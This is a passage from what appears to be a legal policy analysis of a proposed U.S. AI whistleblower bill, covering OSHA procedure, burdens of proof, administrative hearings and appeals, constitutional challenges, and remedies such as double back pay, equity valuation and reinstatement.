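| Messages between her manager, human resources and the release team | They treat her as an obstacle to the release | They discuss only budgets and roles |
| Later job postings | The company soon advertises her job | The company has ended that work |
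| Test logs and records of the fix | Reworded prompts still worked, and the company knew | The company had tested reworded prompts and told her so |

The investigator should ask for the original files with their edit histories, because a final spreadsheet does not show when someone added a name or changed a score.

If the company had already decided in December to dismiss her, it should win, because her January email could not have contributed to the decision. If her manager lowered her score in late January and her name appeared on the list the following week, she should win unless the company has a very good explanation for the new score.

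A harder case lies between these two. Suppose the company listed 20 candidates for dismissal in December, including her, and her manager chose the 12 to dismiss in February. Her earlier scores were mediocre, so he might well have picked her anyway. If his messages show that the email counted against her, she has met her burden. The company must then prove it highly probable that she would have been dismissed even without the email, and mediocre scores alone are unlikely to prove that.

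An investigator who doesn't know how companies test AI models could misread some of this evidence. For example, the company might submit a report stating that after the fix the model refused all 200 test prompts. That result proves little if the company built the filter to block those same prompts. The report might also cover a later version of the model than the one the researcher tested.

Her performance record could also mislead the investigator. A review might criticize her for delaying approvals or reopening settled questions, which looks like an ordinary complaint about her work. But if she missed a deadline because she was repeating the pathogen tests, the criticism is closely tied to the subject of her report. An investigator has to understand the work to notice that kind of connection, which OSHA counts as evidence of retaliation.

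The investigator has to decide only whether the researcher had reasonable grounds to think the company had failed to respond properly, not whether the model was dangerous. This is easier to judge but still takes some technical knowledge. The researcher should explain the tests in plain language in her reply to the company and, if possible, add a statement from an independent specialist.

Confidential data complicates the investigation because OSHA asks the parties to exchange their submissions. A company that hands over its test logs should expect them to reach a former employee who may soon work for a competitor. The company therefore has a legitimate reason to withhold the logs and offer a summary, but the investigator would then see only what the company chose to include.

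The bill protects only a "lawful act", so if the researcher breaks the law by copying the logs before she leaves, she could lose protection for the copying, and the company could cite it as a separate reason for dismissing her. She would be safer telling OSHA what the files are, when the company created them and who has them. If the investigator does not get them, the researcher can ask for them at the hearing or in court, where a judge can order the company to produce them and limit who sees them.

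### Whether "because of" raises the worker's burden

The bill forbids an employer to punish a worker "because of" a protected report. In other employment laws, courts have often read those words to mean that the worker must prove she would have kept her job *but for* the forbidden reason. That is much harder than proving that the report contributed to her firing. The worker, rather than the employer, would also have the burden of proof on the main question in the case, which is what the employer would have done if she had not made the report.

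This should not happen in a Labor Department case, because the bill expressly adopts AIR21's "legal burdens of proof" for complaints to the Secretary. SOX also uses the words "because of", yet the Supreme Court held in *Murray* that the worker had to show a contributing factor. Even UBS's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) accepted that test and disputed only its definition. The Second Circuit relied on "because of" in its 2025 decision, but only to conclude that the report must have been at least partly responsible for the dismissal.

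The burden of proof is less certain in a lawsuit under the kick-out. A clause in SOX applies the AIR21 burdens to an "action" in court. The U.S. Senate bill mentions those burdens only in its subparagraph on "Department of Labor complaints". The next subparagraph, on "District court actions", covers the right to a jury and the time limits but not the burden of proof. An employer could argue that Congress left the AIR21 burdens out of court cases on purpose, and that a jury must therefore give "because of" its usual but-for meaning.

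Suppose there was a 60 percent chance that the researcher on the list of 20 would have been her manager's pick anyway. She would win before the Department, because the company could not meet its high standard of proof. Under a but-for test in court, she would lose, because she could not show that the email made the difference. If courts applied that test, a worker with a close case who used the kick-out could lose a claim she would have won before the Department.

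There are good answers to this argument. The bill applies the same prohibition and remedies in both forums, and the worker can sue because the Department has not decided the complaint in time. Congress is unlikely to have wanted the worker's burden to rise because the Department was slow. Railroad law is a useful precedent. The railroad statute, as published on OpenJurist, applies the AIR21 burdens to "any action" under its paragraph on Labor Department complaints, and federal courts have used the same burdens when railroad workers sue. An enlarged panel of Ninth Circuit judges held that one such worker had met his initial burden because even a small contribution is enough.

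The precedent is inexact because "any action" is broader than the bill's "a complaint filed with the Secretary of Labor". AMLA also places its reference to the AIR21 burdens in the paragraph on Labor Department complaints, so a court may have to answer the question first in a money-laundering case. Congress could settle the question for AI workers by copying the SOX clause into the bill's subparagraph on court actions.

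## Hearings and appeals inside the Labor Department

A worker who disagrees with OSHA's findings must object by the deadline, even if she would rather sue in federal court than have a hearing inside the Department.

### The 30 days after the findings

Each side has 30 days after receiving the findings to send a written objection to the Department's chief administrative law judge. Under the SOX rule, the party must say whether it disputes the findings, the order or both, and the objection counts as filed on the date it is postmarked or sent electronically.

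If nobody objects in time, the findings become the Secretary's final decision. In its AMLA rule, OSHA (2025) maintains that a worker cannot go to district court after a final decision, even one issued after day 180. It reasons that the kick-out exists to get her a prompt decision, and she now has one.

The engineer in the earlier calendar complained on 16 August 2027, so her 180th day is 12 February 2028. Suppose OSHA rejects her complaint and she receives the findings on 10 January. Her 30 days to object end on 9 February, three days before day 180. If she doesn't object by then because she plans to skip the hearing and sue, she loses the hearing, the appeal and the lawsuit.

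A worker who wins before OSHA but is awarded less than she is owed can make a similar mistake if she relies on the company's objection to get her a hearing. She should file her own objection, because OSHA's SOX rule lets the company withdraw its objection with the judge's approval. If no other objection is pending, OSHA's order then becomes final, including the low award.

The 30 days run from receipt of the findings, which can help a worker if they never arrived. In *Rashad v. Ryder*, a case under the trucking safety law, OSHA dismissed a complaint in October 2021. The worker called in January 2025 to say he had never received the letter, and OSHA admitted it could not show he had. An ALJ rejected his objection as more than three years late. The Administrative Review Board sent the case back in August 2025 because the judge had not dealt properly with OSHA's admission. The judge could still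 find that he had waited too long to ask. A worker who moves during an investigation should give OSHA her new address and check on the case regularly.

### How the hearing differs from a jury trial

A hearing before an administrative law judge (ALJ) resembles a trial without a jury. The formal rules of evidence do not apply, though the judge can exclude irrelevant or repetitive material. A worker could therefore offer a former colleague's written account that a court might exclude as hearsay. The judge can also limit discovery, the exchange of evidence before the hearing, to save time. Such limits make the case cheaper but can hurt a worker whose employer holds most of the records.

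Evidence held by third parties may be harder to get. LAW.co's *Centerline Logistics Corp. v. United States Department of Labor* (2026) reproduces a court opinion about a tugboat captain's retaliation case in which the ALJ refused in November 2025 to allow subpoenas for third-party witnesses and records. An AI worker could need test results from an independent evaluator or usage logs from a cloud provider. If her ALJ took the same view, she would have to rely on those companies to provide the evidence voluntarily, whereas a federal court could order them to produce it.

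An ALJ will know employment disputes better than most jurors, but is not necessarily a specialist in whistleblower law. According to the Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, the judges received 12,359 cases in fiscal year 2025, and only 631 were in the category that includes whistleblower complaints. Most of the rest were benefit claims, mainly from civilian contractors injured at military sites abroad. In one recent SOX case, the ALJ thought the law "was created for banking and financial institutions" and dismissed a complaint from an employee of a Walmart contractor. The Administrative Review Board reversed the dismissal in September 2025. The ALJ made this mistake about a law that is more than 20 years old, so ALJs would probably make similar mistakes about a new AI statute.

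Neither the Labor Department process nor a federal lawsuit is private. The Department publishes ALJ and ARB decisions under the parties' names, and the ALJ or the ARB must approve any settlement at this stage and receives a copy. A lawsuit is more visible, because federal courts put the complaint and most later filings on a public docket. A researcher who hopes to work for another AI company may therefore prefer the Department's process.

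Lower cost is another reason to stay with the Department, especially for a worker whose case rests on a few clear documents. A court might also set a higher burden of proof for a worker who sues. An ALJ gives written reasons instead of instructing a jury, which avoids the kind of instruction error that lost Trevor Murray his verdict against UBS. A worker who needs outside evidence, or whose story is likely to move a jury, has more reason to go to federal court. The bill lets only the worker, not the employer, move the case there.

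### Appeals

The losing side can petition the Administrative Review Board to review the administrative law judge's decision. The board can decline, and it may treat any argument missing from the petition as waived. If it accepts the case, it decides legal questions afresh but keeps the judge's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. Substantial evidence is enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the finding, even if someone else might have decided differently.

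| Step | Time allowed | What happens if the time passes |
|---|---|---|
| Objection to OSHA's findings | 30 days from receipt | The findings become final, with no hearing or court review |
| Petition to the ARB | 30 days from the ALJ's decision under AMLA, 14 under SOX | The ALJ's decision becomes final, with no court review |
| ARB's choice whether to take the case | 30 days from the petition | The ALJ's decision becomes final |
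| ARB's decision | 120 days from the "conclusion of the hearing" | The case stays with the ARB |
| Secretary's review | Usually 28 days from the ARB's decision | The ARB's decision becomes final |
| Appeal to a federal court of appeals | 60 days from the final order | The order stands |

Until OSHA writes a rule for AI cases, it will be unclear whether a worker has 14 or 30 days to petition the ARB, so it is safer to assume 14.

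The 120-day limit covers only the ARB's work, because the SOX rule normally treats the hearing as concluded 14 days after the ALJ's decision, not when testimony ends. The ALJ has no fixed deadline for writing that decision.

The Secretary of Labor has been able to review ARB decisions since 2020. A party can ask the ARB to refer its decision to the Secretary, or the Secretary can demand the case within 28 days. Once the Secretary takes a case, the ARB's decision has no legal force unless the Secretary adopts it. The Secretary's decision binds the Department in later cases on the same issue. A single political appointee could therefore decide what counts as a "substantial and specific danger" for every later AI complaint in the Department.

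After the final order, the losing party can appeal to the federal court of appeals for the place where the retaliation happened or where the worker lived at the time. The court decides legal questions for itself but applies the substantial-evidence test to the facts and hears no new witnesses. The Department of Labor reports that federal courts have upheld the ARB in more than 95 percent of appealed cases over the past ten years. If the ALJ believes the manager over the worker, the worker is unlikely to get that finding reversed on appeal.

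### Caseloads and waiting times

The budget figures for ALJs combine whistleblower complaints with other cases, such as wage disputes. Most of the ARB's cases concern retaliation.

| | Fiscal 2025, actual | Fiscal 2026, forecast | Fiscal 2027, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ALJ cases | 631 | 600 | 600 |
| ALJ cases closed | 631 | 500 | 500 |
| ALJ cases pending at year's end | 725 | 825 | 925 |
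| ALJ "pending months" | 14 | 20 | 22 |
| New ARB appeals | 94 | 80 | 80 |
| ARB appeals closed | 73 | 75 | 70 |
| ARB appeals pending at year's end | 84 | 89 | 99 |
| ARB average processing time, in months | 8.84 | 12 | 12 |

"Pending months" matches the number of pending cases divided by the number closed per month, so it estimates how long the judges would need to clear the backlog if no new cases arrived, not the average time to a decision. As a rough guide, a worker who objected to OSHA's findings in 2025 could expect to wait 14 months for an ALJ and nine more for the ARB, almost two years in all. The 2027 forecasts imply a wait of almost three years.

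Those forecasts may be too pessimistic. The Department expected the judges to close 400 of these cases in 2025, and they closed 631. But the number of staff paid from general funds in the judges' office and the appeals boards fell from 128 in 2025 to 103 in 2026, and the 2027 forecast is based on the judges' office hiring 31 people. The budget has no figures on how often workers win at a hearing.

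Individual cases can take far longer. The tugboat captain lost his job in March 2022 and complained that September. OSHA found for him in May 2024, and the company objected on the thirtieth day. The ALJ first scheduled the hearing for July 2025, then moved it to March 2026 and again to October 2026, more than four years after the dismissal.

Craig Watts, who raised chickens under contract for Perdue Farms, filed a retaliation complaint in 2015. The Department of Labor's *FDA Food Safety and Modernization Act (FSMA)*, a list of decisions under the food safety law, shows that an ALJ dismissed it in 2017 for lack of jurisdiction. The ARB ruled in 2019, a federal appeals court returned the case to the ARB in 2020, and the ARB sent it back to the ALJ that May. In January 2025 Watts was still waiting for a hearing. The early dispute was whether a contract farmer counted as an employee. An outside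 tester whom the AI company does not pay could spend years litigating a similar question.

### Challenges based on the right to a jury

Some employers argue that the Constitution bars the Department from deciding these cases. Their main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), which held that a defendant has a right to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) explains that the Court asked two questions. The first is whether the claim is "legal in nature", which depends mostly on the remedy. Courts of law traditionally awarded money to punish or compensate, while courts of equity, which sat without juries, issued orders such as injunctions. The second is whether the case involves "public rights", a poorly defined category of cases that Congress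 can assign to an agency. The category includes immigration and public benefits, and the Court left in place a 1977 decision that added workplace safety penalties.

Whistleblower complaints are hard to classify under this test. Reinstatement is an equitable remedy, and courts have often treated the back pay that accompanies it as equitable too. But the dispute is between two private parties over money.

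So far, employers have mostly lost their challenges to ALJ hearings. Comcast tried to stop an ALJ from hearing a SOX case in which two former executives sought unpaid bonuses. It argued that a claim for bonuses, without reinstatement or back pay, is an ordinary legal claim for money, according to a Reuters column carried by XM. A federal judge in Virginia ruled in September 2025 that sending the case to an ALJ did not violate the company's jury right, according to Law360's *Comcast Corporation et al v. United States Department Of Labor et al*. Perdue lost a similar challenge in March 2026. Judge Louise Flanagan reasoned that the farmers' claims were "essentially for front and back pay", money they would otherwise have earned, according to The Dissenter's *Court Rejects Perdue's Effort To Dismantle Whistleblower Review*.

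That reasoning would protect an AI worker less well. The bill provides double back pay, and the second half is not money she would have earned, so an employer could call it a penalty, the remedy at issue in *Jarkesy*. The bill also allows compensatory damages, another traditionally legal remedy. Her best reply is that her claim involves a public right. Eighteenth-century courts had no claim for workers dismissed for reporting a danger, so Congress created a new right and could choose who enforces it.

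The Supreme Court may soon change the test. In *Sun Valley Orchards*, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that the Labor Department could not use its own judges to collect penalties and back wages from a farm that had broken its promises to visiting workers. The court compared the case to a suit for breach of contract. The justices heard the government's appeal on 10 November 2026 and appeared divided, according to NPR's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (2026). A broad ruling on back wages could undermine the *Comcast* and *Perdue* decisions, though a ruling that rests on immigration law might have little bearing on whistleblower cases.

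The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, went further in *Intuit v. FTC* in March 2026, holding that disputes over private rights belong in a federal court even when the remedy is equitable. Under that approach, calling back pay equitable would not be enough to justify an ALJ hearing.

### Challenges based on the judges' job protection

Employers' second objection is that two layers of job protection give the president too little control over ALJs. The government can remove an ALJ only for good cause, as determined by a board whose members have had job protection of their own.

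This argument has stopped at least one whistleblower case. In December 2025, Sim Lake, a federal judge in Texas, found that the gas company Kinder Morgan was likely to win on the removal question and blocked the Department from proceeding with a complaint against the company while its lawsuit continued (Bloomberg Law, *Labor Department Blocked From Adjudicating Whistleblower Case*, 2025). Two months earlier, an Oklahoma trucking company had raised both the jury and removal arguments in another Texas federal court (Bloomberg Law, *Trucking Company Challenges Labor Department In-House Judges*, 2025).

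Courts elsewhere have been less receptive. In August 2026 Judge Beryl Howell, in Washington, D.C., refused to halt the tugboat captain's case. She held that the company had not shown irreparable harm, partly because it had waited more than two years to sue and had not shown that the ALJ's protection from removal affected anything the Department did. She did not decide whether that protection is constitutional. Her opinion, as published by LAW.co, cites appeals courts in New York, Virginia, Ohio and Colorado that have also refused to presume harm from removal protection alone. She added that if the company lost and later proved a violation of its right to a jury, a new proceeding before a jury might remedy it.

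In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court strengthened the general case against job protection. It struck down the limits on removing members of the Federal Trade Commission and overruled the 1935 precedent that had allowed them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. The decision did not settle the question for ALJs, and it could even weaken the two-layer argument, because if the president can now dismiss the supervising board's members at will, only one layer remains.

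### What an AI company could gain

An AI company could raise both objections against a worker's complaint, and employers' lawyers writing on Mondaq already advise clients to preserve such arguments. If the Department had not issued a final decision after 180 days, the worker could move to district court. That would be a good answer to both objections, because the company would get a jury and an independent judge there.

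The company could still gain time if a court paused the hearing. The worker's three-year limit for suing would probably keep running during the pause, so she should not wait for the constitutional question to be settled. The risk is greater if she stays in the Labor Department process and wins, because an appeals court could throw out the order on constitutional grounds years later, after her time to sue had expired. She could argue that fairness required an extension, but she could not count on one.

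Congress could reduce this risk by letting the employer move the case to court too. The Congressional Research Service notes that proposals to give parties in agency cases this option are already before Congress. It says the option might fix the constitutional problem, because a case would stay with the agency only if both sides agreed. But the change would hurt workers who want the cheaper agency hearing, since a company with a large legal budget could force them into federal court.

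## What a worker who wins receives

A worker who proves retaliation has a right to reinstatement, double back pay and compensatory damages. The bill provides that relief "shall include" all three, so a judge who thinks the violation was minor cannot award only single back pay.

Compensatory damages cover harm that back pay does not. OSHA reads the same clause in AMLA to include emotional distress, as two federal appeals courts had already done under SOX. Compensatory damages also include the worker's legal costs, which could be high if she needs expert witnesses on how a company tested a model. She runs little risk of owing the employer's legal fees. In the Department's process, she can owe at most $1,000, and only if her complaint was frivolous or in bad faith.

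The table compares the bill with related whistleblower laws. Entries for the laws OSHA enforces come from the agency's summary chart. The Dodd-Frank row covers that act's own protection for people who report securities violations, not its amendments to SOX.

| Law | Back pay | Reinstatement order from OSHA before a hearing | Express punitive damages | Cash awards for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
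| AIR21 | Single | Yes | No | No |
| SOX | Single | Yes | No | No |
| Dodd-Frank | Double | No, because claims go straight to court | No | Yes, from the Securities and Exchange Commission |
| AMLA | Double | Yes | No | Yes, from the Treasury |
| The bill | Double | Yes, through AIR21 | No | No |

The National Whistleblower Center says the bill has no cash award because Congress usually creates one when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not done for AI. The bill therefore compensates a worker for the harm the retaliation caused her, however valuable her report was, and gives her nothing if her employer does not retaliate.

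### Calculating double back pay

Suppose an AI company unlawfully dismisses an engineer with a salary of $400,000 a year and another $600,000 of equity vesting each year. She gets her job back after 18 months, having earned $300,000 elsewhere in the meantime. She has lost $600,000 in salary and $900,000 in equity. Her award depends mostly on how the judge classifies the equity:

| Treatment of the equity | Calculation | Award before interest |
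|---|---|---|
| Left out | 2 × ($600,000 − $300,000) | $600,000 |
| Compensatory damages, which the bill does not double | 2 × ($600,000 − $300,000) + $900,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Back pay | 2 × ($1,500,000 − $300,000) | $2,400,000 |

All three calculations subtract her outside earnings before doubling. That is the better reading of the U.S. Senate bill, which doubles the back pay "otherwise owed" to the worker, because a company ordinarily owes only the difference between what she would have earned and what she did earn. OSHA's AMLA rule also requires the Department to account for interim earnings when it sets back pay, though it does not specify whether to subtract them before or after doubling. The engineer could argue that doubling should come first because Congress wanted to deter retaliation and her consulting work did not make the company's conduct less serious. If she won that argument,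 each award in the table would rise by $300,000.

Counting equity as back pay could also work against her. If the stock she lost counts as pay, so does any stock that a new employer gives her. An engineer who joins a start-up for a small salary and a large grant of shares could therefore have more than her new salary subtracted from her back pay.

The Department adds interest, compounded daily, at the rate the Internal Revenue Service charges on unpaid taxes, which is generally three percentage points above the federal short-term rate. At an assumed 7 percent, $600,000 unpaid for two years would grow by about $90,000. A worker who wins in court may get less interest. The Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX)* summarizes a 2014 ruling that applied the ordinary rate for civil judgments to interest after a court's judgment in a SOX case.

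### Whether equity counts, and at what price

This question matters more at AI companies than at most employers. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put Anthropic engineers' median total pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. OpenAI has used restricted stock units, which turn into shares over time, and "profit participation units", which give the holder a claim on profits.

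The law on recovering lost equity is unsettled. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably lets a worker recover vested equity that the company took away and claim unvested equity, either as back pay or as other damages. But they note that courts have called such losses speculative, and that in *Shah v. Skillz* a California appeals court held that stock options are not "wages".

That decision should not settle the question under the bill, because it concerned a term in state labor law. The bill uses the federal term "back pay", which usually covers more than wages. Under OSHA's AMLA rule, back pay can include bonuses, commissions and raises, along with lost benefits such as an employer's contributions to a profit-sharing plan, if the worker has evidence of the amounts. Stock that vests every quarter as part of an agreed pay package looks much more like these than like a speculative investment.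 The engineer would have a weaker claim to a future grant that the company had never promised her.

A judge who counts the equity must also value it. Shares in a listed company have a public price every day. For a private company, the judge could use the company's tax appraisal, the price investors paid in its last funding round, or the price at which employees last sold shares in a sale organized by the company. These values can differ widely, because investors often buy shares with better rights than employees hold, and employees may be unable to sell for long periods.

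The date used to value the shares can matter even more than the method. Suppose the engineer's $600,000 a year was 6,000 shares, worth $100 each on the day she was dismissed. Over 18 months, she missed 9,000 shares. At $100 a share, her double back pay is the $2.4 million in the table. If the judge instead uses the price on the day of the decision, her double back pay is $5.1 million if the shares have risen to $250, or $1.32 million if they have fallen to $40. The bill has no rule on any of this. A worker may lose access to the company's records on the day it dismisses her, so she should keep her grant agreements, vesting schedule and any share valuations the company sent her.

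Gitau and colleagues would rewrite the back pay clause to include "equity or equity-like compensation". Equity would then count as back pay and be doubled with the rest of it, but a judge would still have to decide what it was worth. Congress could make that value less uncertain by naming a valuation date.

### *Wadler v. Bio-Rad*

Sanford Wadler was the general counsel of Bio-Rad Laboratories, a California company that sells medical products. In February 2013 he told the board's audit committee in a memo that he believed that employees in China had broken the federal law against foreign bribery and that senior managers probably knew. Outside lawyers investigated and reported on 4 June that they found no evidence of violations in China. The chief executive dismissed Wadler three days later.

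Wadler sued, and in 2017 a jury found for him under SOX, Dodd-Frank and California law. The trial judge doubled his economic loss under Dodd-Frank. The Ninth Circuit's *Wadler v. Bio-Rad Laboratories* (2019) then removed the doubling:

| | 2017 judgment against the company | Left standing in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Past economic loss | $2.96 million | $2.96 million |
| Doubling under Dodd-Frank | $2.96 million | None |
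| Punitive damages under California law | $5 million | $5 million |
| Total before interest | $10.92 million | $7.96 million |

The Ninth Circuit reversed the doubling because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2018 that Dodd-Frank does not protect people who report only inside their company, as Wadler had. It also set aside the SOX verdict because the trial judge had wrongly told jurors that the bribery statute was a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and it sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether to hold a new trial on that claim. The appeals court upheld the California verdict, which was enough to support the awards for both economic loss and punitive damages.

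An AI worker in Wadler's position would do better under the bill, which protects internal reports and doubles back pay for workers punished for making them. Wadler's case also gives some support for doubling stock compensation. According to the ABA Journal's *Former general counsel's award of nearly $8M upheld*, the $2.96 million consisted of back pay and stock compensation, so the trial judge had doubled stock along with salary. But the case is only an example, because the Ninth Circuit removed the doubling for a different reason and did not decide whether stock belonged in it.

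### Reinstatement while the case continues

Money that arrives years later does little for a worker who has rent to pay now or who wants to keep working on the systems she warned about. When OSHA finds merit in a complaint about a dismissal, its AMLA rule normally calls for immediate reinstatement, even if the company objects. An administrative law judge who rules for a worker can also order reinstatement, which takes effect as soon as the company receives the decision.

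The company can ask the ALJ or the ARB to suspend reinstatement, but the Department allows this only in exceptional circumstances. The company must show that it will probably win, that it faces harm that a later payment could not repair, and that the balance of harms and the public interest favor a suspension.

Some companies have refused to obey preliminary reinstatement orders, and courts disagree about whether a judge can enforce them. AIR21 provides for preliminary orders in its paragraph (2) and final orders in its paragraph (3), and it lets the Secretary or the worker sue to enforce an order issued "under paragraph (3)". Employers argue that this excludes preliminary orders. The Department replies that courts can enforce both because paragraph (2) requires the Secretary to grant the relief described in paragraph (3). It also argues that Congress would hardly have kept reinstatement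 in force during an objection if employers were free to ignore it.

In *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies*, a trial judge in Connecticut ordered a company to reinstate its employees immediately, with the pay they would have earned had it obeyed OSHA's order. On appeal in 2006, the three Second Circuit judges wrote separate opinions. One thought courts had no power to enforce such an OSHA order, another voted against the employees without deciding that question, and the third would have enforced it.

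Four years later, in *Solis v. Tennessee Commerce Bancorp*, the Secretary of Labor asked a federal court in Tennessee to enforce a preliminary order to reinstate George Fort, a bank's chief financial officer. The judge adopted the reasoning of the *Bechtel* dissent and ordered the bank to take Fort back, according to the Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Digest*. Within two weeks, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court above it, halted his reinstatement, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Sixth Circuit stays Goerge Fort's reinstatement, without considering the public interest* (2010). The Sixth Circuit relied on the balance of harms and did not decide whether courts can enforce preliminary orders, according to JD Supra.

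The Third Circuit's *Gulden v. Exxon Mobil Corporation* (2024) shows how this uncertainty can harm a worker. Lindsey Gulden and Damian Burch believed that Exxon had overstated the value of an oil field by about $20 billion. After Exxon dismissed them, OSHA investigated for 20 months and ordered Exxon to reinstate them in October 2022. Exxon refused to do so for more than 600 days. A trial judge in New Jersey ruled that the court could not enforce the order. While their appeal was pending, Gulden and Burch used the SOX kick-out to sue Exxon directly, and the ALJ then closed the Department's case. Two of the three appeals judges held that the reinstatement order ended when that case closed, leaving nothing to enforce. They vacated the New Jersey ruling without deciding whether it was right.

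Judge Arianna Freeman dissented on that point but would still have ruled against the workers. She agreed that enforcement would serve the purpose of SOX but found no words in AIR21 that gave courts the power. Her reading of the text is more natural, and it would apply equally to the bill, which adopts the same AIR21 procedure. A Virginia court that refused enforcement in 2006, in a decision later vacated, pointed out that Congress expressly allowed courts to enforce preliminary orders in the trucking safety law.

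Refusing to reinstate a worker would at least cost a company more under the bill than it cost Exxon, because the bill doubles back pay and SOX does not. If the engineer had no other earnings, each month the company kept her out would add about $67,000 to her double back pay, or about $167,000 if equity counts. A company that expects to win, or a very rich one, might still accept that risk.

A worker who holds a reinstatement order should therefore think carefully before using the kick-out, since she will probably lose the order. In court she can ask for a preliminary injunction ordering the company to take her back until the trial. She would have to meet the same test that a company must meet to suspend an order in the Department, so the burden moves from the company to her. Irreparable harm is usually the hardest part to prove, because a later award can replace lost salary. Her best evidence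 might be harm that money cannot undo. Gitau and colleagues point out that many AI workers hold visas that depend on their employer, so they can lose the right to stay in the country if they are dismissed. An OSHA finding in her favor would also help her show that she is likely to win.

The bill's AIR21 procedure includes preliminary reinstatement, which Gitau and colleagues overlook when they describe the bill as granting relief only after a worker has won. Their proposal to add interim relief would still be valuable, because the California law they want to copy lets a state official ask a court for an injunction once there is reasonable cause to believe that an employer has retaliated. A federal version would give the Labor Department a way to enforce its own conclusions.

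### Returning to a frontier laboratory

A company that doesn't want a safety researcher back could restore her title and salary under a reinstatement order but withhold the access to unreleased models, computing power and internal discussions that she needs to do her work. The order should therefore specify the access she had before. If the company then withheld it because of her report, she could allege new retaliation, but she would have to start over with a new complaint.

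The company might argue that it can no longer trust her with valuable secrets, or that her colleagues will not speak freely in front of her. Judges have good reason to be skeptical if the distrust arose because she told a regulator about a danger, since accepting the argument would let the company use its hostility to the report as a reason to keep her out. The argument is much stronger if the company discovers after dismissing her that she had copied model files without permission, and can show that it would have dismissed her for that alone.

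In *Welch v. Cardinal Bankshares* (2005), a case in the Department of Labor's digest, a small bank objected to reinstating its former chief financial officer because he would have to work closely with people who disliked and distrusted him. The administrative law judge agreed that the hostility was real but ordered reinstatement, because friction alone is usually not enough to prevent it. The judge also rejected the bank's objection that someone else now had the job.

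In *Hagman v. Washington Mutual Bank* (2006), the ALJ awarded the worker *front pay*, which replaces future earnings when reinstatement is unsuitable. If she had returned, she would have had to deal with a manager who had threatened her, and other managers continued to blame her performance even after the bank had accepted OSHA's findings. The award was $642,941, based on the assumption that her career would recover in ten years.

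An AI company with several research groups could often solve the problem by moving the worker to another manager. At a small laboratory where everyone works on the same model, the facts may be closer to those in *Hagman*. OSHA also has a temporary alternative called *economic reinstatement*, in which the company pays the worker's salary and benefits while she stays at home. Neither side has a right to choose it. It would protect her income, but a year away from frontier models could leave her skills out of date. It also would not help a researcher whose main aim was to make the system safer.

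Front pay has two disadvantages for an AI worker. First, the bill doubles only back pay. If the engineer's next job pays $700,000 a year in salary and equity instead of $1 million, three years of front pay comes to $900,000 before any discount for early payment. Second, she needs good evidence of what she would have earned. In *Jones v. Southpeak Interactive* (2013), a federal judge denied a former chief financial officer front pay because she asked for five years of it without expert evidence or much explanation for that number. Predicting the value of an AI company's stock several years ahead would be even harder.

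Back pay and front pay may also end if the employer shuts down. In *Kalkunte v. DVI Financial Services* (2009), the ARB cut off both when the bankrupt company let its last employee go. A worker at an AI start-up that runs out of money could win her case but lose most of what she would otherwise have been awarded.

### Whether doubling replaces punitive damages

The National Whistleblower Center accepts that the bill does not provide punitive damages, but argues that double back pay "serves a similar purpose" and spares workers the heavy burden of proving that they deserve punitive damages. The Center is right about the burden. Wadler won punitive damages after his lawyers showed that the chief executive had written a negative performance review after dismissing him and backdated it. Zuckerman Law, a firm that represents whistleblowers, regards this as the apparent reason for the large award.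 Few workers will find evidence like that. Under the bill, a worker who proves retaliation gets double back pay without having to prove malice.

Double back pay works poorly as punishment, however, because its size depends on the worker's loss, not on how badly the company behaved. If the engineer finds an equally well-paid job after a month, her double back pay is about $67,000, or $167,000 with equity. If she starts the new job the next day, it is zero, even if the company forged documents to justify dismissing her. She could still recover for distress and legal costs, but no part of the award would be meant to punish the company. Competitors are often keenest to hire the researchers whose warnings matter most, so retaliating against those researchers could cost a company the least.

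Even a doubled award can be small for the employer. Gitau and colleagues compare the $600,000 the engineer would receive if equity does not count with the $6 billion a year that a company might spend on stock compensation, which is 10,000 times as much.

A worker could ask for punitive damages under the bill's last category, "any other appropriate remedy". Section 11(c), the workplace safety law, gives her some support, because it provides for appropriate relief in similarly general terms and OSHA lists punitive damages among the remedies under it. But AMLA's wording is almost the same as the bill's, and OSHA doesn't list punitive damages under that law. The railroad, public transit and seamen's laws allow punitive damages of up to $250,000, which suggests that Congress provides for them when it wants them in this kind of statute.

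A worker may recover more under state law. Wadler's $5 million came from a California claim that he brought alongside his federal ones, and many AI workers are in California. A worker with strong evidence of malice has a reason to prefer court, because the Department can't decide state claims.

Gitau and colleagues would add a civil penalty of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. Unlike double back pay, the penalty would not shrink when the worker found a new job. Under their draft, the Secretary of Labor would impose the penalty after an agency hearing. Since *Jarkesy*, an employer would have a serious argument that such a penalty requires a jury trial. Congress could avoid the problem by having the Department seek the penalty in federal court.

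## How slow the program is and how often workers win

Few workers who complain to OSHA get an official finding in their favor. Between fiscal years 2018 and 2023, the agency found merit in 203 of about 19,000 cases, or 1.1 percent. About a quarter of the cases settled, and OSHA dismissed more than half. These figures give an AI worker a realistic idea of what to expect, but they do not prove that OSHA got the dismissals wrong, because many good claims settle or move to court before OSHA rules on them.

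### Complaints, staff and backlog

The Department of Labor gives recent figures in its budget request for fiscal 2027, the year that began in October 2026:

| | Fiscal 2025, actual | Fiscal 2026, planned | Fiscal 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 14,125 | 13,701 | Not given |
| Cases docketed | 3,352 | Not given | Not given |
| Investigations completed | 3,245 | 2,574 | Not given |
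| Average age of pending cases | 151 days | 260 days | 185 days |
| Cut in the backlog of oldest cases | 24% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Whistleblower staff | 114 or 141 | 114 | 76 |

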